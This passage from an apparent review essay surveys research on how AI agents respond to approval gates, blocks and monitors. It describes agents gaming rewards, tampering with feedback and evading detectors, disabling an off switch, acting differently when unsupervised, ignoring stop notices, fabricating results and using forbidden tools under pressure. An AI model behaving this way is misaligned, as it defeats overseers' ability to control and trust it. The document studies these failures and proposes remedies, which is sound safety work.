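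*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyses a similar weakness in training an agent to avoid refusals. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The rate of interventions is a linear function of those frequencies, so the policies with the fewest interventions form a face, or flat side, of the set of all possible policies. This face contains only the best policy if the overseer intervenes at every departure from the best action, but it is large and contains many poor policies if the overseer blocks one specific bad action. For example, if the overseer stops a simulated lander only for descending too fast, the lander can avoid every intervention by never landing.

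An email gate is an overseer of this narrow kind. Sending the safe version, copying the list and doing nothing all avoid refusals, so the refusal rate can't be used to distinguish them. Pronovost and colleagues propose keeping the new policy close to an earlier one that already does the task fairly well. This helps if the earlier policy rarely copies lists. With the 70/20/10 policy above, however, the limiting case of their method gives the same 67% and 33% as removing the email action, so copying still triples.

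### Why approving each action is not enough

A company could respond by checking every action, including copies and tickets. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a sequence of individually permitted actions can still break a rule about the task as a whole. They consider a single agent that makes a finite series of tool calls, with a guard that evaluates each call based on the current state and the action. The overall rule requires the agent to stay within the user's task, use sensitive information only for its declared purpose, respect where data came from, stay within the consent given, and use delegated authority only after a fresh check.

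Four of these parts concern a single run of the agent, apart from some cases of tracking where data came from. A monitor that keeps enough information about the run can enforce them. Consent is the clearest case, because several disclosures may each be acceptable but together exceed what the user agreed to. In one test, an agent built on Qwen3-30B exceeded this limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 failures in 60, while one that tracked the running total left none and blocked none of the harmless control runs. An agent built on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, so the first guard's failure to track the total does not always lead to a violation.

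The impossibility result concerns purpose. Suppose the agent may use complaint dates to decide whom the call centre phones first, but not customers' health notes. No single call list need look wrong. The violation shows only if two runs have the same dates and different health notes, and the lists come out in a different order. Pandey and colleagues state the requirement for any two runs t and t′:

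if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, hi is the sensitive context, and obs is what the agent discloses. D selects the part of the sensitive context that the agent may use for the declared purpose, and α selects the features of the disclosure that are relevant to the rule.

They prove that this requirement cannot be reduced to a test of single runs, unless the permitted information already determines the disclosure, in which case there is nothing to violate. The proof is that a single run always agrees with itself, so by this definition every run is compliant on its own, and any alarm about it is false. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore detects no violations.

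That makes the theorem sound stronger than it is, because an alarm counts as false even if the agent is using the health notes. A companion theorem about agents that behave randomly avoids this objection. A safe agent and a leaking agent could both have produced whatever a monitor sees in one run, so no monitor can always tell them apart. Comparing runs helps, but when agents behave randomly, any finite number of runs gives only statistical evidence.

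Pandey and colleagues conclude that a company has three ways to detect such violations: accept some false alarms, audit the agent offline on varied cases, or compare runs during operation. It can also prevent them by using only permitted information to produce each disclosure, which here means withholding the health notes from the agent. The proofs do not depend on any particular model or tool, but the experiments used small, synthetic tasks, and a real company may struggle to specify D and α.

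The impossibility does not apply to the refused email and the copied list. Both actions appear in the same run, so a monitor that records the refusal and has access to the folder's read permissions can detect the copy. A gate that checks each action in isolation lacks that information and misses the copy.

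## Reinforcement learning experiments with restricted actions

When a block during training removes a rewarded action, an agent can find another way to get the same reward, do its task less well, or give up the reward. An experiment can show how often the agent takes another route only if it leaves one open, and many of the best-known experiments did not.

### A person blocks moves in Atari games

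In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on three Atari games while a person watched every frame and blocked moves the researchers had declared catastrophic. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle out of a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was not allowed to lose a life on the first level. When the person blocked a move, the game received a safe move instead and the agent received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, the Blocker, an image classifier that had learned to imitate the person's decisions, took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

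Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The first two games provide little evidence about substitution, because the block didn't stop the agents from doing anything they relied on to score. Pong gives no reward for entering the forbidden zone, and the Space Invaders agents did not seem to use the one strategy that involved shooting through their own barriers. In Road Runner, however, an agent can gain by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats the first level, where it scores more easily than on the second.

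An early version of the Blocker stopped the agent's usual way of getting killed. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to prevent this because its training data contained few examples of that position. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

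Strictly speaking, the Blocker failed on demand, because it examined these moves and let them through. The agent kept trying moves until it found a death that still earned reward, so the Blocker's misses were not random, and a reliability figure from the first few million frames would have been badly wrong later. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker let through about a twentieth as many deaths.

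They also calculated how much human time the method needs. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 frames. The Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, which took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one frame in 100,000 contained an attempt, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. An automatic approver that learns from a manager's refusals would have the same difficulty with an agent whose requests are nearly always fine. Later work on robots has tried to reduce the human's workload. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent learns when to step in, what correction to make and when to hand back control, with a person as a backstop.

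### An off switch and an absent supervisor

In the off-switch world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent has to walk down a corridor to a goal, and half the time an interruption freezes it there until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by pressing a button off the direct path. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct path takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the agent isn't interrupted, while the detour by the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. A frozen agent loses a point per step up to the 100-step limit, so the direct path earns (42 − 100)/2 = −29 on average, and an agent that maximises reward does better to press the button.

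Researchers trained two neural-network agents in this world for a million steps. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaboration of Q-learning, did not, but only because the researchers had changed its code to learn from the action that took place instead of the one it had selected. Pressing the button counts as defeating the interlock. The agent had no other route to substitute, because it must cross the interruption tile to reach the goal.

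Another world in the suite has a shortcut that is punished only when a supervisor is present, which is the case in half of all episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. This gap in supervision resembles the one at the hospital where doctors needed no approval after 10 pm, except that the agents could not wait for the supervisor to leave or move a forbidden trip to an unsupervised episode.

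### Shields and masks

A *shield* is a program that uses a model of the agent's surroundings to work out which actions are safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes placing a shield either before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shielded and unshielded training in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. Software calculates the agent's lowest achievable chance of ever touching lava before training, and the experimenters set thresholds for how strict the shield should be. In the second, the agent has to avoid a pursuer. The shield was based on the worst moves the pursuer could make, so the agent could learn its task without having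 to learn evasion by trial and error.

These shields restrict an effect, such as touching lava, so they cover every path to it. The agent has no other route to shift to, so the experiment cannot measure substitution, but it does illustrate a way to prevent it. The protection is only as complete as the shield's model of the environment. Software can generate an exact model of a grid world, but nobody has such a model of a company's folders, tickets and mailing lists.

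*Masking* removes some actions from the agent's options at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) applied it to invalid moves in a game with a very large set of actions. Masking continued to work well as the number of invalid moves grew, but penalising invalid moves did not, and agents trained with penalties sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. These agents performed worse without substitution, which suggests that heavy penalties for refused requests could leave an agent that does little useful work.

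The same study found that agents still behaved usefully after the researchers removed the mask. This offers less reassurance about approval gates, because an invalid move in a game achieves nothing, whereas a gated action usually advances the agent's goal. Training under a mask also gives the agent no direct feedback on the masked action. Suppose an agent starts out equally likely to email the July list, copy it to the shared folder or send the version without names. With email masked, training makes sending the version without names eight times as likely as copying, while the scores for emailing and copying don't change. If someone then removes the mask, the agent emails the full list in one task out of ten. In a real neural network the actions share parameters, so the figure could be higher or lower.

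Saunders and colleagues report more direct evidence on what happens when a block ends. In their comparison condition, a person blocked every catastrophe at first, and afterwards the agent received only large penalties. The agent mostly avoided catastrophes but never stopped causing them entirely. The Pong agent that remained under the Blocker also kept attempting catastrophes, in about 1.2% of episodes, and stopped completely only when the researchers switched off both its learning and its randomness. They attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it has not practised recently. An agent that rarely makes a mistake is rarely penalized for it, so it can forget to avoid it. A long run without refusals is therefore weak grounds for removing an approval gate if the agent is still learning.

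### A budget for harm in Safety Gym

The A2C and Rainbow agents also had to cross an island without touching the water. Both learned to do it, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times first, because neither algorithm could use the safety information it received. Many researchers use Safety Gym to test *constrained* algorithms, which can use this information. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Safety Gym as a set of simulated robots that turn and move towards a goal while avoiding unsafe areas. The environment reports reward and cost as separate numbers.

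One of the standard algorithms is PPO-Lagrangian, which *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes as a version of PPO, a common policy-gradient method, with explicit constraints. A Lagrangian method maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost, d the limit on cost and λ the current price of harm. After each round of training, the algorithm also updates the price:

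λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η sets how fast the price changes. Suppose the limit is 25 and a robot that cuts through unsafe areas averages a cost of 40. With η = 0.01, the price rises by 0.15 per round until detours become worthwhile. If the cost then drops to 20, the price falls and the robot starts cutting corners again. A robot that profits from shortcuts will therefore tend to settle near the limit and use up its allowance of harm. It also reaches fewer goals than an unconstrained robot, because detours take time, so some loss of performance is part of the design.

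In Safety Gym, the robot incurs a cost when it enters an unsafe area by any route, so it cannot avoid the cost by going in another way. But Safety Gym has several kinds of cost, so an experimenter could test for substitution by limiting only one and recording whether the others rise.

### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can interfere with their own reward. In a 3D game, an agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then a large one worth 10 behind a locked door. The distance between movable blocks encodes the reward the agent receives. An ordinary agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. An agent whose reward did not pass through the blocks disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, and earned 14.8.

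The researchers then trained a detector for tampering and used it to penalise the agent and end the episode. The detector caught every tampering episode from a separate agent. But an agent trained against it still tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode. The rise from 78% to 84% means little, since ordinary agents varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. More importantly, the detector failed to reduce tampering by an agent that had learned to get past it. This is substitution in the sense that the agent moved from a penalised form of tampering to an unpenalised one with the same payoff.

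*Decoupled approval* removes the reward for tampering without having to detect it. A supervisor rates actions by their long-term usefulness. In each state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy π, carries out the first, and asks the supervisor about the second, k. If the first action corrupts the feedback by an amount c, the agent receives δ(s, k) + c, where δ is the true rating, and it changes its policy in proportion to

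[δ(s, k) + c] ∇ log π(k | s).

The gradient ∇ log π(k | s) points in the direction that makes action k more likely, and it averages to zero over actions drawn from the policy. The amount c that tampering adds to the rating does not depend on k, so its contribution also averages to zero and the agent gains nothing by tampering. This holds only if tampering shifts the ratings of all actions equally, because an agent that could inflate the rating of one particular action would still benefit.

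With decoupling, a policy-gradient agent tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the agent that did not depend on the blocks for its reward, and its return of 13.7 was about 7% lower than that agent's. An agent with the same ratings but no decoupling tampered in 18% of episodes and earned 13.4, so most of the improvement over the ordinary agent came from using approval at all. For Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. These agents were free to tamper but largely stopped doing so. However, the supervisor was a program that had learned from the true rewards, and a person's ratings would be less accurate.

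### Training without credit for later success

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses plans in which one step sets up a reward for a later one. An ordinary agent learns each step from the immediate reward plus all later rewards. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", it learns from the immediate reward plus an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be. A later reward therefore cannot reinforce the step that made it possible.

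The researchers trained agents both ways in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. The code earned reward by passing those tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent received the same two rewards, but success with the code did not reinforce the choice of tests. It scored lower on its own tests but much better on tests the researchers had held back.

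In the second environment, a grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera's view can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that the ordinary agent did this in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never did and completed the task as intended in 99.9%.

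The third environment looks like a clear case of substitution. A language model summarises a loan application and then decides on the loan from its own summary. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. Nationality predicts the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predict it only 70% of the time, so an agent that ignores nationality can earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The ordinary agent earned more than that and almost never triggered the monitor. Changing the nationality on an application changed its decisions. The MONA agent stayed close to 0.4.

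However, the penalty does not seem to have caused the agent to use nationality without mentioning it. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still used nationality without mentioning it. The model had tended to leave nationality out even before training. The agent therefore exploited a route the monitor didn't cover, but only the accidental reversal revealed that the monitor hadn't led it to do so.

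MONA lowers performance because the agent also fails to learn good strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, because they consider the risks from those systems still limited. MONA's benefit also depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how the rest of the task turned out, instead of on a prediction, the agent went back to using nationality. Heath tried approval from a learned model in Camera Dropbox and saw no camera blocking, but the agent did the job properly in only 11.9% of episodes. This lower performance without substitution may partly reflect a training run of 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

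MONA also cannot prevent misbehaviour that pays off in a single step, such as copying the July list to the shared folder. It would discourage the copying only if the overseer rated it badly. To do that, the overseer would need to know who can read the folder, and an overseer who knew that could put a gate on the folder anyway.

### Language models with one kind of cheating penalised

In the closest tests of substitution, a model can cheat in several ways and is penalised for only some of them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which Qwen3-8B, a small language model, must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns a solution and the test that checks it, and gets full reward if the solution passes. It can cheat by returning a test that accepts anything, by deleting the rule that each number may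 be used only once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The researchers' monitor detects only tests that accept anything.

With no penalty, the model learned to cheat in the first way on most puzzles. With a penalty for detected cheating, it stopped doing that completely and instead deleted the rule on about 26% of puzzles, up from 1.6% before this training. The monitor did not detect these deletions, so a developer who relied on it would have seen a cheating rate of zero. The size of the penalty made little difference.

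*Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the puzzle, reports a better result from penalties. Its training used information about whether the model had really cheated, and the model's true performance recovered and kept improving. The two studies used different models, but the main difference is probably that the penalty in *Countdown-Code* covered cheating in general, while the other study's penalty covered one method. *Countdown-Code* also found that one strict prompt-based remedy reduced the true success rate to zero.

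In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems, scoring it with tests that had three known flaws. When the model was cheating on about 40% of problems, they copied it several times and continued training each copy under different conditions. For three of the copies, they fixed two of the flaws without telling the model. Within 60 steps, the remaining flaw accounted for 85 to 91% of each copy's cheating.

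Another copy of the model trained on a complete set of tests, so only correct solutions earned reward. Its cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while correct solutions became more common. A gate on the effect should lead a model to abandon cheating in this way. When the flawed tests came back, the model reached a cheating rate of 25% of problems after 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

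| Restriction | What it missed | Forbidden result without it | Forbidden result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Blocker in Road Runner | deaths in unfamiliar positions | 0.005 deaths per frame | 0.002 on average, higher late in training |
| Detector in Uesato and colleagues | some forms of tampering | 78% of episodes | 84% of episodes |
| Penalty in Ward and colleagues | two of three ways to cheat | most puzzles | about 26% of puzzles |
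| Fixes in Beigi and colleagues | one of three flaws | about 65% of problems | 49–61% through the remaining flaw |

The amount of substitution varied between experiments. In Ward and colleagues' puzzle, at most about half of the cheating moved to another method, and the rest stopped. This comparison is rough because two of the three runs without a penalty collapsed during training. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the one flaw left unfixed produced at least three-quarters as much cheating as all three had together. A plausible reason for the difference is that their model was already cheating regularly when the other flaws were fixed, whereas Ward and colleagues' model had rarely used the other methods. If so, substitution should be common for an agent that already knows many ways to move a file.

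None of these figures estimates how often a gate causes substitution in practice. Ward and colleagues say they chose environments in which penalties lead to undetected cheating. All four experiments also trained the agent against the restriction for many rounds, while an agent that meets a new approval gate at work has had no such training. The results apply most directly to a company that uses its gate's refusals as penalties in further training. That training could teach the agent to use the shared folder while the gate's refusal rate falls.

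### Two remedies for incomplete monitors

Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor to decide which part of the model learns from a run, instead of whether to penalise the run. They add two sets of neurons to the model. Flagged runs change only one set, and other runs change both. After training, the researchers delete the set that learned from flagged runs. Training gives the model no incentive to hide its cheating, because it still rewards the detected method. In the number puzzle, all kinds of cheating fell to nearly zero after the deletion. On a version where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The method can fail if the undetected behaviour has little in common with the detected kind, and it sometimes reduces performance more than a penalty does.

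The other remedy is to keep updating the penalties. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that looks for new undesired patterns in a model's answers during training and penalises them as they appear. In counselling and creative writing, it allowed longer training and produced better answers than the original reward alone. Because the system can respond only to behaviour that has already appeared, it would not prevent the first leak of customer records, though the delay may be acceptable for clumsy prose.

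## Controlled tests of language-model agents with blocked or missing tools

An agent gets around an approval gate only if it can find another route and then takes it despite the refusal. Experiments with language models have tested whether agents can find another route much more thoroughly than whether they take it after being refused.

### Coding agents with fewer tools

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with three sets of tools. One was the agent's normal set, which has a shell for running commands and separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Another kept the shell and the reading tools but dropped the editing tools. The smallest set had a single tool that runs Python code and shell commands. The agents worked on 100 tasks that required changes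 to an existing software project, and on a collection of self-contained computing tasks.

For each agent and type of task, pass rates with the three tool sets differed by less than three percentage points. Costs varied more, with the single tool costing from 24.6% less to 14.4% more than the cheaper of the other two sets, although the increase was not statistically significant.

The pass rates held up because every set kept a general-purpose tool. A shell can read, search and edit files, so the agents lost some convenience but hardly any abilities, and the experiment doesn't show how agents respond to losing an ability. It also shows that a gate on one named tool may cover very little. With the smallest set, agents edited files without calling an editing tool, so a gate on that tool would have checked none of their edits.

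Yang and colleagues ran both agents with approval prompts switched off, so neither had an action refused. Codex has no setting that disables its built-in editing tool, so they instructed the agent in the prompt not to use it. This instruction was enough to keep direct use of the tool below 1%, but the agent lost almost nothing by following it.

### Coding agents under security restrictions

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, took away abilities as well as tools. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, with and without security restrictions like those companies use. Under the strictest rules, an agent could contact only a fixed list of internet domains, could write to only a small part of the file system, and could not use administrator rights. The operating system applied these limits to every program the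 agent started, so changing tools did not lift them.

Success rates fell for all 12 agents, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and the largest cost increase. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest cost increase, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points. Three runs per task are too few to rank the agents, but the pattern suggests that some of them spend more effort looking for another solution.

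Each task comes with a reference solution, and 50 of these still worked unchanged under the rules. Another 32 tasks needed a different solution, which the researchers wrote, and 7 became impossible. On the 50 unaffected tasks, the success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, which is still more than three-quarters of the original rate.

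The cost figures suggest that many of those successes are switches to a new route, though not all are, because an agent may have had its own way of solving the task from the start. Costs on the affected tasks rose to about 2.6 times their normal level, compared with 1.14 times on the others. The researchers also read 200 restricted runs by one agent on two tasks, and attributed 97% of the cost shift to workarounds such as building software from source or finding substitute data.

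Agents rarely gave up. The table shows how runs ended on the 82 tasks that remained possible.

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest rules |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The scoring slightly understates how well the agents adapted. On one task, all 36 runs under the strictest rules failed the original check, which looked for a program in a location the rules made read-only. When the researchers also accepted a copy in the agent's own workspace, 29 of the 36 runs passed.

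Nobody had told the agents about the rules, so none of this was disobedience. A blocked website returned only an error code, and a blocked write looked like any other file-system error. Most of the workarounds were probably also acceptable. The rules restricted where software came from, and nearly every blocked download had an equivalent on a permitted site. An agent that fetched the same package from a permitted site complied with that restriction.

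This persistence would be less welcome after a manager's refusal. About a third of the runs with complete logs hit at least one block under the strictest rules, and runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 blocked attempts. Some of these were presumably attempts to reach different sites. Still, an agent that responded this way to a refused email would try many other ways to send it, and would get around the refusal if any of them was left unblocked.

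### What agents do after a failure or a refusal

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) examines what agents do immediately after a tool fails, whereas *Boundary-Bench* scores how a run ends. In one of three software setups, agents called a different tool after 68% of failures, retried the same tool after 21%, and made no further call after 11%. In the other two setups, they called a different tool after 33% of failures and made no further call after 44% and 49%. The different tool may not have the same effect as the failed one, since the agent may just be moving on to the next part of its task. The figures also cover responses to faults rather than to denials.

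Agents seem to respond differently when the failure is a clear denial. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports 2,100 runs in which four agents worked with failing tools on a real file system that enforced its permissions. Depending on the agent, 19% to 68% of runs recovered correctly and 6% to 26% ended with a wrong answer presented as fact. The type of failure mattered more than the model. Agents mostly reported failure after a hard denial, but invented answers in up to 38% of runs when tools returned incomplete data.

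An invented answer is a different problem from substitution. If the agent in the customer-records example falsely reports that the call centre has the list, no records leak, but the employee may not find out until customers complain that nobody has called. Counting only the tasks that agents report as finished would fail to separate these cases from real substitutions.

*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct figures on substitution. Nine low-cost models reached an effect they had been refused in 3% to 30% of runs, without being prompted to find another way. Binding the refusal to the effect stopped this in the paper's tests.

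### Refusals that give a reason

An agent can also learn from a refusal what is missing. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a program that checks every tool call against formal rules before the call runs. The agents handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. A typical rule allows an exchange only after the customer has confirmed it. In one version, the agent learned from a refusal only that the call had not run. In another, the agent received the rule that the call had broken and a suggestion for meeting it, such as asking the customer to confirm.

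| | Bare refusal | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked calls per refused action | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

Giving agents a reason for the refusal reduced repeated attempts and helped more of them meet the requirement. "Carried out properly" means the agent supplied what was missing and then repeated the call, so these 34 and 48 cases count as compliance rather than evasion. Even with a reason, agents completed only about one refused action in eleven. That rate overstates their failure, because the rules forbade some actions outright and many blocked calls were malformed or used a tool that belonged to the customer.

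The refusals reduced task completion only slightly. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no checks, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with refusals that gave reasons, and only the drop with bare refusals was statistically significant. For a company with an email gate, adding reasons is an easy improvement. A message such as "the recipient is outside the company, ask the manager" gives the agent something useful to do other than trying again.

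The rules covered all 43 of the agents' tools, so the agents could not switch to an unchecked tool. Only their written replies to customers were unchecked. Sankar and colleagues ran a separate test with malicious requests, some of which could cause harm through the reply alone. In customer service and travel, those requests succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without checks and 30.2% with them. These results show no sign that blocking tool calls pushed harm into the replies, but they are weak evidence on that question because the requests targeted the replies from the start.

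The results come from one model family, Qwen, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and a stronger model might be better at both meeting a requirement and finding a way around it.

### Notices that ask an agent to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents obey a notice to disconnect when nothing enforces it. Each agent had a working login for a server and a harmless task, such as checking how much disk space was free. When the agent connected, the server displayed a notice that prohibited automated access and asked AI agents to disconnect and tell their operator. The login still worked, so the agent could ignore the notice.

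With a prohibition notice, four of the five models withdrew without running a command in a combined 66 of 80 runs. With no notice, agents completed the task in 98 of 100 runs, so the notice caused the withdrawals. The fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, mostly produced garbled output and registered the notice in only three runs. No agent withdrew in the 176 runs in which it saw a milder notice asking it to slow down or take care.

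The agents were less consistent when the request to stop arrived mid-task. Munirathinam asked them to check several things about a server and sent a stop notice after the first or second command.

| Model | Withdrew at login | Stopped mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | not tested |

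Whether an agent noticed the stop request depended on where it appeared. In the main experiment with the two OpenAI models, neither mentioned a notice in a command's output. When the same text arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but finished the task anyway. A refusal therefore needs to be clear, but clarity may not be enough to stop the agent.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least compliant of the four models at login but by far the most compliant mid-task. With 20 runs per cell, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the reversal is too large to be chance. A company that tests its agent only with refusals at the start of a task could badly misjudge how the agent responds to a refusal midway, which is when the manager refuses in the customer-records example.

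Munirathinam also changed the harness to end the run whenever a stop notice appeared. This worked in all 120 runs across six models, because the harness no longer left the decision to the model. Without this change, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 runs on the same task. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100. Ending the run after a refused email would prevent the agent from copying the list to the shared folder, but also from offering a version without names.

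### Knowing when not to act

A test of whether an agent stops after a refusal should also check that it stops for the right reason, because an agent that gives up at every difficulty would pass but be useless. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair but not in the other, which differs by a single detail, such as a missing tool that the task requires, missing essential information or a contradiction planted in the records. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses to act scores zero.

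An agent counts as having stopped only if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. Going quiet halfway through does not count, and neither does expressing doubts but carrying out the action anyway. When a task involves changing something, a log check confirms that the agent did not make the change, and a language model judges its final message.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%. On average, models did the right thing in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but only 59.1% of those that called for restraint. In 74% of the failures in scenarios where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already seen the relevant information in a tool's output and carried on anyway.

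Models that were good at the tasks were not noticeably better at holding back. Within a model, success on one half of a pair was almost uncorrelated with success on the other (average correlation −0.10). Newer versions of Claude and Gemini improved mainly by getting better at holding back, whereas newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. This difference between developers suggests that restraint depends on how they train a model and does not simply follow from greater ability.

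Agents did best when the tool they needed was missing, handling 67% of these pairs correctly, compared with 28% when two sources of information conflicted. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always stopped at a missing tool if they had completed the matching task with the tool present. In *Boundary-Bench*, by contrast, agents almost never stopped early, probably because coding agents on a command line can usually build a replacement, while the agents in these tests had a fixed list of tools and no substitute. These results are therefore weak evidence of what agents do when a workaround is available.

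A few failures are close to substitution. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 used another tool in place of a required verification step. In another, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each acknowledged that the tool for verifying a $500 transfer was missing and then made the transfer. But no person refuses a request in any of the eight kinds of scenario, so the scores don't measure how often the models comply with a denial.

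### When the permitted tool keeps failing

Operators defeated safeguards on some machines because there was no safe way to do the job. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) puts language models in a similar position. Each of its 979 scenarios has two tools that could complete the agent's task. The instructions forbid one of them and explain the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, with a message that the agent did not cause it, so the agent can finish only by using the forbidden tool. The scenarios concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves, and all the tools are simulated.

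If the agent does not use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure, for instance by moving a deadline closer or threatening to replace the agent. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point. The table shows six of the 12 models.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
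| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

On these averages, the models gave in to pressure in about a third of the scenarios in which they had at first held out. They did so despite understanding the rule. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly, their answers identified the tool as forbidden in more than 99% of cases. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average further, to 64.2%, although the instructions still identified the tool and described its consequences. Some models apparently respond more to alarming words than to the harm itself. This matters for an email gate because an action called "copy file" sounds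 harmless no matter who can read the folder.

More capable models did not do better. The correlation between a model's score and its rating on a public leaderboard was only about 0.10. Sehwag and colleagues describe more capable models as slightly riskier in one place and slightly safer in another. The discrepancy hardly matters, because with 12 models a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The individual results are more informative, since o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both among the strongest models of early 2025 but were at opposite ends of the table.

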